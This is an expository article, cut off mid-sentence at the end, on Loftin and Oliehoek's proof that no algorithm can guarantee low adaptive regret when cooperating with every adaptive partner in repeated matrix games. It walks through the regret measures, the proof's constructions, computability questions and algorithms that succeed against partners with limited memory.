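# Loftin and Oliehoek's proof that no algorithm can learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner

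## The problem: an unknown partner who reacts to what you do

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that cooperates with unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement. A driverless car faces this problem at a junction where the other vehicles run another company's software or are driven by people. One natural approach is to let the agent learn by watching its teammate, trying different actions, and keeping what works. This is reasonable when the teammate's behavior is fixed, but it becomes much harder when the teammate is also learning, because each trial may change how the teammate behaves next.

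*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proves that no learning algorithm can overcome this difficulty with every partner. In the theorem, a learner, Alice, repeatedly plays a simple game with a partner, Bob. In some such games, whatever algorithm Alice uses, there is a Bob with whom she earns less in the long run than if she had always played one particular action. This Bob forgives all her earlier mistakes, so she could still get that action's full payoff if she settled on it late. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, her loss can be close to one half.

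Alice's algorithm is fixed first, and then a Bob is chosen who defeats it. This order matters because no single Bob defeats every algorithm. An algorithm that happened to start with the right action and keep playing it would do well with him.

### What Alice knows and how she scores

Alice and Bob each have a finite set of actions. In every round they choose at the same time, and a table G gives the payoff G(a, b) when Alice plays a and Bob plays b. The table stays the same from round to round, which makes this a repeated matrix game. Alice knows the table but not Bob's strategy, which is the rule that gives the probabilities of his next action for every possible history. A history is the list of both players' actions in all rounds so far. Alice's own strategy is a rule of the same kind, and a learning algorithm produces one for any given game. Both strategies must also cover histories that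 never occur, because otherwise we couldn't ask what Bob would have done if Alice had acted differently.

Play never ends, and Alice's score is her long-run average payoff. If she follows strategy π and Bob follows φ, her score counted from history h onward is

$$V(\pi,\varphi \mid h)=\liminf_{s\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A_s \mid h\big]$$

where $A_s$ is her average payoff over the first s rounds after h. With no h in the formula, the count starts at round one. The "lim inf" is there because a running average need not settle. A Bob who cooperates for 10 rounds, refuses for 100, cooperates for 1,000 and so on keeps it swinging for ever, and the lim inf takes the low end of the swing.

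Scoring this way is very generous to a learner. Any finite stretch of play counts for nothing: Alice can waste a million rounds and still get a perfect score, provided she does well from then on. So when the theorem has her failing, slow learning is not the reason. (The same feature makes the model unlike any real team, which doesn't have for ever.)

The setup doesn't include Bob's own payoffs. Loftin and Oliehoek have in mind two agents with a common goal, but they let Bob follow any strategy, so they don't need to specify what he wants. This makes the theorem broad, but it also invites the objection that a Bob with sensible aims might never behave like the Bob in the proof.

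### Two kinds of regret

Alice's performance is usually compared with that of a set of alternative strategies, called experts. A perfect score would be an unfair benchmark because Bob may be a bad partner. If he plays at random, for example, nobody could do well with him. In the proof, each expert plays one fixed action forever, which makes for a weak benchmark. Alice's regret is the difference between the best expert's score and hers. The difficulty is deciding what Bob would have done if she had followed the expert.

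External regret, the standard measure in the theory of online learning, keeps Bob's actions exactly as they were. Over s rounds it is

$$R^{\text{ext}}_s=\max_{e}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{s}\sum_{n=1}^{s}\Big(G(e,b_n)-G(a_n,b_n)\Big)\right]$$

where the $b_n$ are the actions Bob took in response to what Alice really did. Adaptive regret, the measure in the theorem, has Bob play the whole game afresh against the expert:

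$$R^{\text{adapt}}(\pi,\varphi)=\max_{e}V(e,\varphi)-V(\pi,\varphi)$$

The two would agree if Bob didn't react to what Alice does, but they can give opposite results when he does. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, show this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose Bob plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying Alice's previous move.

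If Alice always cooperates, so does Bob, and she earns 0.6 a round. If she had always defected and Bob's actions had stayed the same, she would have earned 1 a round, so her external regret is 0.4 a round. If Alice always defects, she earns 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each round after that. Bob's actions are now nearly all defections, and no fixed action would have done better against them, so her external regret is zero.

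| Alice's play against tit-for-tat | Long-run average payoff | External regret per round | Adaptive regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

If Alice tries to keep her external regret low, she will therefore learn to defect and earn a third of what she could have earned. She could not have earned the extra 0.4 that she supposedly gave up by cooperating, because Bob would have stopped cooperating one round after she did.

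Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, pointed out that external regret compares the player with someone who secretly plays a different sequence of actions while the opponent keeps reacting to the player's original one. They added that a learner can game this measure by finding an action that provokes the worst possible response forever and repeating it. Its regret is then almost zero, because every alternative looks equally bad. In its place, they defined policy regret, which lets the opponent react to the alternative actions and is essentially adaptive regret over a fixed number of rounds. Liu and colleagues still use the idea, and their own measure coincides with Loftin and Oliehoek's adaptive regret when strategies can use unlimited memory.

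In general, a player cannot keep both kinds of regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a simple environment. If the player's last two actions were the same, repeating that action gives a reward of 1/2 and changing it gives 1. If the last two actions differed, every action gives 0. The best plan is to choose one action and stay with it, for a reward of 1/2 a round. But in every round of that plan, switching would have given 1, so external regret grows by 1/2 a round. The player can keep external regret low only by accepting almost no reward.

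### One slip and no second chance

Adaptive regret is the fairer measure, but without some limit on Bob it asks too much of Alice. Loftin and Oliehoek's first example shows why. Alice chooses a row, Bob chooses a column, and the numbers are Alice's payoffs:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Right is a safe choice for Bob because it yields 1 whatever Alice does. Alice might face either of two partners. Left Bob plays Left until Alice plays Bottom, then plays Right forever. Middle Bob plays Middle until Alice plays Top, then plays Right forever. Game theorists call such strategies grim triggers. Either Bob is an excellent partner if Alice knows which one he is, because she can earn 2 a round by always playing Top with Left Bob or always playing Bottom with Middle Bob.

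But Alice has to make her first move before Bob has shown her anything. Let p be the probability that she opens with Top. It is the same p whichever Bob is across the table. With Left Bob she can still reach an average of 2 only if she opened with Top, and after any slip she gets 1 a round for ever, so her score is at most

2p + 1·(1 − p) = 1 + p.

With Middle Bob, by the same reasoning, it is at most 2(1 − p) + p = 2 − p. The two bounds add up to 3, so the lower one is at most 3/2. Alice can average 3/2 with either partner by tossing a fair coin once, then playing Top for ever on heads and Bottom for ever on tails. Nothing she learns later can improve this guarantee, because her first move has already ruled out an average of 2 with one of the two Bobs. Her adaptive regret is therefore at least 1/2 against at least one of them. The theorem uses payoffs between 0 and 1, so these numbers have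 to be halved for comparison. The available payoff is then 1, Alice can guarantee only 3/4, and her regret is 1/4.

External regret does not capture this loss. Suppose Alice plays Bottom in every round against Left Bob, who plays Left in the first round and Right in every later one. With Bob's actions held fixed, Top would have earned her 2 instead of 0 in the first round and the same as Bottom in all the others. Her average external regret over s rounds is therefore 2/s, which goes to zero as s grows, while her adaptive regret, on the table's original scale, is 1.

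The player's odds can be far worse than a coin toss. *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, a 2003 paper by de Farias and Megiddo, gives an example using matching pennies, a game in which the player wins 1 if the two coins differ and loses 1 if they match. The opponent fixes a secret string of heads and tails and plays at random while the player makes her first moves. If those moves match the string, he plays tails forever and she can win every round. Otherwise he keeps playing at random and she averages zero. If the string has length ten, then for any player who does not know it, there is at least one string that she has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching.

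Loftin and Oliehoek grant that a grim trigger may look unrealistic in a cooperative setting, but they find it plausible that an agent would fall back on a safe, mediocre routine when its partner opens with something unexpected. Their conference slides label Right the "safety" action for that reason. Still, an impossibility theorem that relied on such partners would not be very informative, because it would rest on the fact that nobody can undo a first move. Arora and colleagues' 2012 proof that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret is open to this objection. Their adversary picks an action that the player has some chance of opening with, and if she opens with it, she suffers the maximum loss in every later round, whatever she does.

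### Partners who forgive

The interesting case is a partner who does give second chances. "Second chance" can be defined precisely in two ways, and the theorem depends on the difference between them.

De Farias and Megiddo introduced the stricter condition and called such an opponent flexible. In Loftin and Oliehoek's notation, Bob is flexible if each expert e has a value $\mu_e$, and there are constants c and r, with r above 1/4, such that

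$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\lvert A_s-\mu_e\rvert \ \big|\ h\,\big]\le c\cdot s^{-r}$$

for every history h and every number of rounds s, where $A_s$ is again Alice's average payoff over the s rounds after h, and she follows e in all of them. In words: if Alice tries an expert for s rounds, her average over the trial will be within c·s^(−r) of the expert's long-run value, in expectation, no matter what happened before. Take c = 1 and r = 1/2. A trial of 100 rounds then brings the expected error down to 0.1, and 10,000 rounds bring it down to 0.01. The figures are the same at the start of play as after years of blunders. A Bob who ignores history and draws his action from the same distribution every round has r = 1/2, which is ordinary sampling error, so the requirement that r exceed 1/4 leaves some room for partners who settle down more slowly.

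Grim triggers are not flexible. With Left Bob, Top is worth 2 before a slip and 1 after it, and no single $\mu$ fits both values. Alice can succeed against flexible partners, and de Farias and Megiddo gave an algorithm that does.

The weaker condition is Loftin and Oliehoek's own. Bob is open-ended if each expert e has a value $\mu_e$ such that

$$V(e,\varphi \mid h)=\mu_e \quad\text{for every history } h.$$

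Here too, past play never reduces an expert's long-run payoff. Alice knows that she will eventually learn an action's true value if she keeps playing it, but she no longer knows how long that will take.

Every flexible partner is open-ended, because the expected average payoff over s rounds differs from $\mu_e$ by no more than the expected error. That error is at most c·s^(−r), which shrinks to zero as s grows. But not every open-ended partner is flexible, and the counterexample is an ordinary partner.

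He uses fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules in game theory. Bob keeps a tally of Alice's past actions and plays whatever would have done best against that record:

$$b_t\in\arg\max_{b}\ \sum_{n=1}^{t-1}G(a_n,b)$$

This assumes that Alice and Bob have the same payoffs, as they would in a team. In *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023) think real agents, including humans, are more likely to do something like this, building a picture of their partner from experience and acting on it, than to follow the algorithms that theorists design to keep regret low.

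In the game with Left, Middle and Right, suppose Alice plays Top for 100 rounds and this Bob settles on Left. When she changes to Bottom, Bob's tally still has more Tops than Bottoms, so he keeps playing Left and Alice gets 0. After 100 rounds of Bottom the tally is even and he is indifferent. After 101 he moves to Middle, and she earns 2 a round for as long as she keeps playing Bottom. If she had begun with 1,000 rounds of Top, she would have needed 1,001 rounds of Bottom. Bob always switches eventually, but it takes him about as many rounds as Alice had spent playing Top.

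That shows he is not flexible. If he were flexible with c = 5 and r = 1/2, a trial of 100 rounds would have an expected error of at most 5/√100 = 0.5. But if Alice plays Top for 200 rounds and then tries Bottom for 100, she earns 0 throughout the trial, while the long-run value of Bottom is 2, so the error is 2. For any other constants, Loftin and Oliehoek get the same result by having Alice play Top for 2(2c)^(1/r) rounds and then try Bottom for half as many.

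Bob is open-ended, though, and Loftin and Oliehoek prove this for every game with finitely many actions in which the two players share their payoffs. Suppose Alice commits to action e after a history of |h| rounds. Let ε be the difference in payoff between Bob's best reply to e and his next best, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Each new round of e adds at least ε to the best reply's lead over any inferior one, while each old round can reduce that lead by at most 1. So after more than |h|/ε rounds of e, Bob must choose the best reply, and he keeps choosing it for as long as Alice plays e. This bound is cautious. In the example, ε is 1/2 on the theorem's scale, so after 100 rounds of Top the bound allows Bob 201 rounds to switch, but he needs only 101.

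This Bob is slow to change because he gives every round equal weight, however old. De Farias and Megiddo observed that a player who discounts old rounds behaves much like one with a short memory, and is flexible in the same circumstances. If Bob multiplies the weight of each past round by 0.9 whenever a new round is played, seven rounds of Bottom are always enough to make him switch, whether Alice played Top for a hundred rounds before that or for a million. Alice can't see how Bob weights past rounds, yet a modest change in the weighting makes him flexible.

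Earlier work had also found problems with slow partners. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, describe a learner who starts in heaven and can either pray or curse. One curse sends him to hell, where he suffers the maximum loss in every round from then on, so the rule is a grim trigger. They then soften it so that a learner who is in hell at round t returns to heaven if he prays for t rounds in a row. Praying now achieves the best long-run result from any point in the game, but the number of prayers needed grows with the length of the game so far, so no fixed number is always enough. Their own algorithm tries each expert for longer and longer periods and never stops exploring. It curses again too soon, and with probability one it ends up in hell permanently.

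## How the proof defeats every algorithm

Poland and Hutter's learner ends up in hell because it never stops exploring. A learner that does stop may settle on the wrong action. Loftin and Oliehoek build their proof on these two weaknesses. They construct one Bob for learners that eventually settle on an action and another for learners that never do, then deal with learners that might do either.

The proof uses the coordination game, in which each player has N actions and the payoff is 1 when both choose the same action and 0 otherwise. With N = 10, Alice's experts are the ten strategies of always playing the same action. If Bob picks one of his ten actions at random in every round, then whatever Alice does, she matches him about one round in ten, averages 0.1, and learns nothing from watching him. The harmful Bobs in the proof look just like this random Bob unless Alice does something she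 is unlikely to do.

### Alice settles

With any partner, a passive algorithm settles permanently on a single action with probability one. For example, a learner that tries each of the ten actions for 100 rounds and then keeps whichever did best is passive.

Bob first needs a deadline, a round after which Alice is unlikely to change her action. When Alice plays with the random Bob, the probability that she changes her action after round τ never rises as τ grows, and it tends to zero because she eventually settles on one action with probability 1. So for any small δ > 0, there is a round τ after which she changes her action with probability at most δ (Lemma 5.2).

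Next, Bob works out how likely Alice is to have settled on each of the ten actions by then. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one action, say action 7, has a probability of 1/10 or less. Bob plays at random for the first τ rounds. After that, he plays 7 whenever Alice's previous action was 7, and otherwise keeps playing at random. Call him the switching Bob.

Bob is open-ended, meaning that past play never changes what an action is worth in the long run. Whatever the history, if Alice commits to 7, Bob joins her by round τ + 2, or after a single round if τ has already passed, so 7 is worth 1. Every other action is worth 0.1. He is even flexible, because a trial of 7 contains at most τ + 1 rounds before he joins her, whatever the history. Passive algorithms therefore fail with partners whom de Farias and Megiddo's algorithm can handle.

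As long as Alice does not play 7 after round τ, she cannot tell the switching Bob from the random one, so she settles on a wrong action just as often with either. She can average more than 0.1 only if she settles on 7, which has a probability of at most 0.1, or if she has not settled by round τ, which has a probability of at most δ. Even if she scored 1 in those cases, her overall score would be at most 0.1 + δ + 0.1. Always playing 7 would have scored 1, so her regret is at least 0.8 − δ. For general N, the bound is (N−2)/N − δ (Theorem 5.3).

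The learner with the 100-round trials makes her final choice in round 1,001. She bases it on results from Bob's random play, so if she breaks ties at random, she picks each action with probability 1/10. Her expected score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, a regret of 0.81. Trials of a million rounds would not help, because Bob would play randomly for ten million rounds instead.

### Alice never settles

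With probability one, an active algorithm keeps changing its action forever. The switching Bob does not defeat a learner who keeps returning to 7 and notices what happens there, so Loftin and Oliehoek use a Bob who predicts her actions. They sketch the idea in their slides with the earlier game of Left, Middle and Right. If Bob expects Alice to play Top for n rounds, he plays his safe action for n + 1 rounds and moves to Left only if she is still playing Top.

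Each time Alice changes her action in the coordination game, Bob forecasts how long she would keep the new one if he played at random. She is certain to change eventually, so he can choose a number of rounds, σ, that makes the probability of her lasting longer as small as he likes (Lemma 5.5). He then plays at random for σ rounds. If she still hasn't changed, he matches her until she does.

This forecasting Bob is open-ended too. If Alice commits to any action after any history, the current σ eventually runs out because it is finite, and Bob matches her from then on. (Histories that her algorithm would never produce also need a σ, but any finite number will do.) All ten actions are therefore worth 1. Alice could get the full payoff by sticking with any action, but she almost never sticks with one long enough for Bob to start matching her.

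Bob has to make infinitely many forecasts, so he can't allow the same chance of error in each, however small. If each forecast had a 0.5% chance of failing independently, the chance of at least one failure in the first thousand would be about 99%. Alice could take advantage of this by keeping her action, after a long string of matches, for a million times as many rounds as she has played so far. She would still be an active learner, because she would move on eventually, but her average would stay close to 1. So Bob allows a δ/2 chance of error in his first forecast, δ/4 in the second, δ/8 in the third, and so on. The chance that any forecast fails in the whole infinite game is then at most δ.

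The extra caution need not add many rounds to Bob's wait. If Alice changes her action with probability 1% in every round and Bob sets δ at 0.01, he waits about 530 rounds the first time, and each further change makes the next wait about 70 rounds longer.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, Alice sees only random play, and her average payoff is 0.1. Her regret is at least 0.9 − δ, or (N−1)/N − δ in general (Theorem 5.6). The theorem covers both de Farias and Megiddo's algorithm and Poland and Hutter's.

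### Alice might do either

Most published algorithms are either active or passive, but it is easy to write one that is neither. Alice could toss a coin at the start, then follow an active algorithm on heads and a passive one on tails.

Let γ be the probability that she never settles when her partner plays at random, and let x = (N−2)/N − δ. The switching Bob now does less damage, because Alice may escape him by never settling. Her regret with him is at least x − γ. The forecasting Bob does less damage too, because if Alice settles he ends up matching her. Her regret with him is at least γ((N−1)/N − δ), which is more than γx. Whoever constructs Bob knows γ and can pick whichever Bob is worse for her:

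$$R^{\text{adapt}}\ \ge\ \max\{\,x-\gamma,\ \gamma x\,\}$$

As γ rises, x − γ falls and γx grows, so the maximum is smallest where the two are equal. Setting x − γ = γx gives γ = x/(1+x), and both terms are then x²/(1+x). Since x is less than 1, this is more than x²/2, which is the bound in the main theorem, Theorem 4.7:

$$R^{\text{adapt}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right]^2$$

The table shows the values as δ goes to zero.

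| N | x | γ that minimizes the bound | x²/(1+x) | Published bound, x²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.320 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 0.495 | 0.485 | 0.480 |

The version in the conference proceedings states the theorem for every N ≥ 1, but it cannot hold when N = 1. The bracket is then a little below −1, and squaring it gives a regret of more than 1/2, yet Alice has only one action, so her regret must be zero. A later revision requires N ≥ 3 and δ below (N−2)/N.

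As N grows, the bound approaches 1/2. Loftin and Oliehoek give no matching upper bound, meaning an algorithm that keeps regret down to 1/2. For large N, no such algorithm exists, because a single Bob can replace both Bobs in their proof. This Bob is not theirs, but he uses the same ingredients. Let 7 again be the action Alice is least likely to settle on when her partner plays at random. Bob always responds to the other nine actions by playing at random. Each time Alice starts playing 7, he forecasts how long she would take to drop it, considering only the futures in which she eventually does, and plays at random for longer than that. If she is still playing 7 by then, he matches her for as long as she continues.

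Alice's partner is open-ended, because 7 is always worth 1 and the other actions are always worth 0.1. He starts to match Alice only if she settles on 7, which has probability at most 0.1, or outlasts one of his forecasts, which has probability at most δ. Otherwise she averages 0.1. Her regret is therefore at least 0.8 − δ for any γ. For general N it is at least (N−2)/N − δ, which approaches 1, the largest possible regret, as N grows and δ shrinks.

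### A bad partner for each algorithm

In the theorem, Alice's algorithm is fixed before Bob is constructed. Whoever constructs him therefore knows every probability in the algorithm, though not the outcomes of her coin tosses, and chooses τ, action 7 and every σ to defeat it. The same Bob may not defeat a different algorithm.

Arora and colleagues' 2012 theorem also constructs an adversary for each player. So does one of Liu and colleagues' lower bounds, which uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with two extra opening actions for the opponent. The opponent checks whether Alice is more likely to start by cooperating or by defecting. He then chooses the opening that gives him at least an even chance of defecting in round two, and he repeats his round-two action forever. He resembles a grim trigger because Alice's first move binds him permanently, whereas Loftin and Oliehoek's Bobs defeat her algorithm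 without ever ruling out an option.

Forgiveness helps Alice in one way, because no finite list of forgiving Bobs can defeat every possible Alice. The two grim triggers, Left Bob and Middle Bob, were enough to do so, even if Alice knew that she faced one of them. If she knew that her partner was one of a hundred forgiving Bobs, she could hold each action for longer than the most patient of them required, notice when he began to match her, and keep playing that action. Her regret would be close to zero. But this is a new algorithm, and another Bob, who is not on the list, defeats it.

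The theorem is therefore a worst-case result and doesn't show how often such partners occur. Fictitious play is a good test case, because Loftin and Oliehoek introduced open-ended partners partly to include it. Appendix B proves that a Bob who uses fictitious play is open-ended. A short inference from that proof shows that, in a fully cooperative game, he is an easy partner for an Alice who knows he is using it. She finds the highest entry in the payoff table and keeps playing its row. Bob eventually moves to a column that pays that amount, and no strategy could earn more in the long run. In the coordination game, any row works, because he starts to match her in the second round.

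So the theorem does not rule out cooperation with slow learners of this kind. Alice struggles because she knows only that Bob will eventually adapt, so his delays could be designed to defeat her algorithm.

### Changing the measure instead of the partner

Requiring Bob to be open-ended is one way to excuse Alice's early mistakes. Loftin and Oliehoek also try building the excuse into the measure of failure. Their open-ended regret is

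$$R^{\text{oe}}(\pi,\varphi)=\max_{e}\ \inf_{h}\ V(e,\varphi\mid h)\;-\;V(\pi,\varphi)$$

The "inf" means that each expert starts from the worst possible history, as if an enemy had chosen Alice's moves for as many rounds as he liked, to do as much harm as possible, before the expert took over.

Under this measure, setting off a grim trigger need not cause regret. With Left Bob, Top is now valued at only 1, its value after a slip. If Alice slips in the first round and earns 1 in every later round, her open-ended regret is zero, whereas her adaptive regret was 1. If she plays Top from the start, her open-ended regret is −1.

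The same lower bound holds for both kinds of regret (Corollary 5.8). With an open-ended Bob, an expert earns the same long-run payoff after any history, so the worst history gives the same value as the start of the game, and the two kinds of regret are equal.

### Whether Bob can be a computer program

The proof shows that a harmful strategy for Bob exists mathematically, but it might be one that no computer could carry out, even if Alice's algorithm is an ordinary program.

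The switching Bob is always computable, because given τ and the number 7, his program takes only a few lines of code. The forecasting Bob is computable when Alice is active. His program can simulate her n rounds ahead, then n + 1, then n + 2, until the probability that she has changed her action is high enough. The search ends because she is certain to change.

If Alice might either settle for good or change, the search can go on forever. For example, if there is a 30% chance after some history that she has settled for good, the probability that she has changed never rises above 70%, however far ahead the program looks, and Bob never makes his move. To find the right σ, he would have to exclude the futures in which she has settled, and no finite simulation can identify those futures. Loftin and Oliehoek conclude that Theorem 4.7 applies only if we allow uncomputable partners. They leave open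 whether a computable algorithm could guarantee no adaptive regret with every computable open-ended partner.

Uncomputable strategies arise easily when the score is a long-run average. In *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, Dargaj and Simonsen (2020) study cases where Bob is a program but no program can play the best reply to him. In their construction, certain rounds test whether Alice can tell if the t-th computer program, run on its own number, stops with the output zero or with some other output. Bob runs these programs for longer and longer and punishes Alice for ever once he catches a wrong answer. Some sequence of actions passes every test, but no program can produce it. Dargaj and Simonsen prove that such a Bob exists exactly when Alice's highest possible payoff is more than Bob can hold her to. The game with Left, Middle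 and Right qualifies, because she can earn 2 and he can hold her to 1. In the coordination game, Alice could run a deterministic Bob's program herself and match him every time, so no such Bob exists.

Nobody appears to have published a direct answer to Loftin and Oliehoek's question since 2022. The nearest result is in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues. They construct a class of strategies that includes every computable one, along with learners in the same class whose replies to one another become nearly optimal. These learners are only limit-computable, which means a program can approximate their choices increasingly well but can't determine how close its approximation is. The players also discount future payoffs, so a reward that takes a million rounds to arrive counts for almost nothing. In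 Loftin and Oliehoek's model, Alice's whole score can depend on such a reward.

The answer to Loftin and Oliehoek's question, as they worded it, seems to be no. The argument requires only their two Bobs and a more careful count.

Suppose first that γ is less than 1, so that Alice has some chance of settling when her partner plays at random. The switching Bob is computable, and by round τ she has settled on a wrong action with probability at least 0.9(1 − γ − δ). If she has, she averages 0.1, whereas action 7 would have given her 1. Otherwise she averages at most 1. Her regret is therefore at least 0.81(1 − γ − δ), which is positive when δ is less than 1 − γ.

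If γ is exactly 1, the forecasting Bob's search ends after every history that can occur, so he is computable as well, and her regret is at least 0.9 − δ. (To get a finite wait after impossible histories too, his program can search on the probability that the history occurs and Alice then keeps her action. It gives each history its own small allowance, and the allowances add up to δ.)

No computable algorithm can therefore guarantee zero regret with every computable open-ended partner. But this argument does not exclude a very small regret. If γ is 0.999, the switching Bob guarantees only that Alice's regret is at least about 0.0008, and the stronger bounds for computable algorithms rely on a Bob who may be uncomputable.

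## Limits on the partner that make learning possible

Both Bobs in the proof defeat Alice by holding back for longer than she is likely to wait. Limiting this delay is the natural remedy, and most of the positive results do so by assuming that Bob forgets.

### Trials that grow longer

De Farias and Megiddo designed their strategic experts algorithm for flexible partners, whose reactions Alice can measure within a fixed number of rounds. She plays in phases and follows a single expert throughout each one. For every expert e she keeps two numbers, both starting at zero: N_e counts the phases in which she has followed it, and M_e is the average payoff it has earned her. Phase i has three steps:

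1. With probability 1/i, Alice explores by picking an expert at random. Otherwise she picks the expert with the highest M_e and breaks ties at random.
2. She adds one to N_e and follows the expert for N_e rounds. An expert's first trial therefore lasts one round and its hundredth lasts a hundred.
3. She takes her average payoff R over those rounds and updates the expert's record:

$$M_e\leftarrow M_e+\frac{2}{N_e+1}\,(R-M_e)$$

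The fraction gives every round equal weight. After N phases with an expert, Alice has followed it for 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N+1)/2 rounds. The latest phase accounts for N of those rounds, a share of 2/(N+1).

Alice explores in about 7.5 of the first 1,000 phases on average, and in only two or three of the next 9,000. Exploring therefore barely lowers her average reward in the long run. But she never stops exploring, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so every expert gets infinitely many trials.

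Alice needs long trials even with a simple partner. Suppose Bob plays tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, where the payoff is 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection. In the first round of a trial, he copies her last action before the trial, so a very short trial measures the effect of her old action more than that of her new one. The table shows her average payoff when she switches action at the start of a trial.

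| Rounds in the trial | Switching to cooperation | Switching to defection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

Cooperation looks worse in trials of up to three rounds and better in all longer ones. If Bob is flexible, every expert has such a cutoff, and it stays the same however long the game has lasted. Alice's trials keep growing, so they eventually pass it. De Farias and Megiddo prove that, with a flexible Bob, her long-run average is, with probability one, at least the value of the best expert.

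They also prove, without assuming anything about Bob, that in the long run Alice earns at least as much as each expert earned in the rounds when she followed it. That can be much less than the expert would have earned if she had followed it from the start. Loftin and Oliehoek point out that she fixes the length of each trial when she picks the expert, so an open-ended Bob who knows her algorithm can play randomly until the trial is over, and the expert's record then includes only rounds against random play.

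Alice can also fail with a Bob who means well. Suppose both players get 1 for Top with Left, 2 for Bottom with Middle, and 0 otherwise. Bob uses fictitious play and opens with Left. He moves to Middle once Alice has played Bottom more than half as often as Top. Alice has about an 18% chance of playing Top in all of her first ten phases, which last 55 rounds and earn her 1 a round. If she does, she will almost certainly stay with Top. By phase 1,000 she has played Top for nearly 500,000 rounds, while she has typically tried Bottom only two or three times, for one round the first time, two the second and three the third. Bob would need to see about 250,000 rounds of Bottom before he switched. Bottom therefore still earns her nothing when she tries it, and she keeps earning 1 a round from Top when she could have earned 2.

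Poland and Hutter's algorithm, follow-or-explore, allows Bob's delays to grow a little. In phase t, Alice explores with probability t^(−1/4). Otherwise she adds a random bonus to each expert's record and follows the expert that then ranks highest. She learns only from the expert she is following because, as Poland and Hutter (2005) explain in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, Bob would have reacted differently to another expert, so she can't know what that expert would have earned.

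A trial in phase t lasts t^(1/16) rounds, rounded down, so Alice runs her first two-round trial in phase 65,536 and her first three-round trial in phase 43,046,721. The bound on her average shortfall after T rounds is proportional to T^(−1/10), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Poland and Hutter concede that their bounds seem irrelevant in practice unless there are few experts.

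According to Loftin and Oliehoek, this approach works as long as the trial length that Bob requires grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played. The fourth root of a million is about 32, but the fictitious player in the last example would require 500,000 rounds of Bottom after a million rounds of Top.

### A partner who remembers only m rounds

A stricter assumption, that Bob's reaction depends only on Alice's last m actions, gives a faster guarantee. Arora and colleagues showed in 2012 that Alice can then keep policy regret low by slowing down any standard algorithm with low external regret. Whenever the algorithm picks an action, she plays it for τ rounds, then gives the algorithm the average payoff as if it came from a single round. After m rounds of the same action, Bob can't distinguish her from someone who has always played it, so only the payoffs from the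 first m rounds of each batch can mislead her.

If the original algorithm's total regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the slower version over T rounds is at most

$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau$$

The first term grows with τ because every bad choice lasts τ rounds. The second covers the m misleading rounds in each batch, and the third covers any rounds left over at the end. If T = 1,000,000, m = 5, τ = 100 and R(J) = √J, the total is 10,000 + 50,000 + 100 = 60,100, or about 0.06 a round. With a billion rounds and τ = 1,000, the average falls to about 0.006 a round. Alice doesn't need to know m, because she can let τ grow with T until it exceeds any fixed memory.

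This assumption rules out fictitious play. Less obviously, it also limits Bob's m-round memory to Alice's actions. If Bob could also see his own last action, he could hold a grudge for ever with a one-round memory by repeating that action, because it would record the grudge.

### Repeated policy regret

Liu and colleagues, who presented their work at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026, wanted a measure that covers such partners. Their repeated policy regret, written here in payoffs rather than losses, is

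$$R_T=\max_{\hat\pi_{1:T}\in\mathcal C_T}U_T(\hat\pi_{1:T},\varphi_{1:T})-U_T(\pi_{1:T},\varphi_{1:T})$$

where $U_T$ is Alice's expected total payoff over T rounds. The subscript 1:T means that each player may use a different strategy in every round. Alice succeeds if $R_T/T$ tends to zero. As with adaptive regret, Bob reacts to the alternative strategy $\hat\pi$, which Liu and colleagues call the comparator. But the comparator no longer has to be a fixed action. It can be any sequence of strategies in the set $\mathcal C_T$, including ones that respond to Bob.

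Steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner is almost optimal as measured by repeated policy regret. Alice can do better only by defecting in the final round, when her partner cannot respond. That raises her payoff in that round from 0.6 to 1, so her total regret is 0.4, however long the game lasts.

Liu and colleagues then prove that Alice can't keep the new regret low in general unless three conditions hold. Two of them restrict the comparator, and a coin-guessing game shows why. Alice guesses heads or tails, and in each round Bob picks the side she is less likely to guess, so she is wrong at least half the time. If the comparator may change its strategy freely from round to round, it can guess right every time, and Alice's regret is at least 0.5 per round. The total change in its strategy must therefore grow more slowly than T. The comparator must also have imperfect recall. Otherwise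 it could use one unchanging strategy that determines the round number from the length of the history and makes the correct guess for that round.

The third condition is that Bob, too, must have imperfect recall. The proof uses the opponent described earlier, who decides in round two whether to cooperate or defect and then repeats that choice forever. He needs only a short memory to do this, so limiting the number of rounds he remembers isn't enough.

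Liu and colleagues therefore assume that Bob's memory fades. Let h be the last L rounds, and let h′ and h″ be any two histories that could have come before them. For every action b, they require

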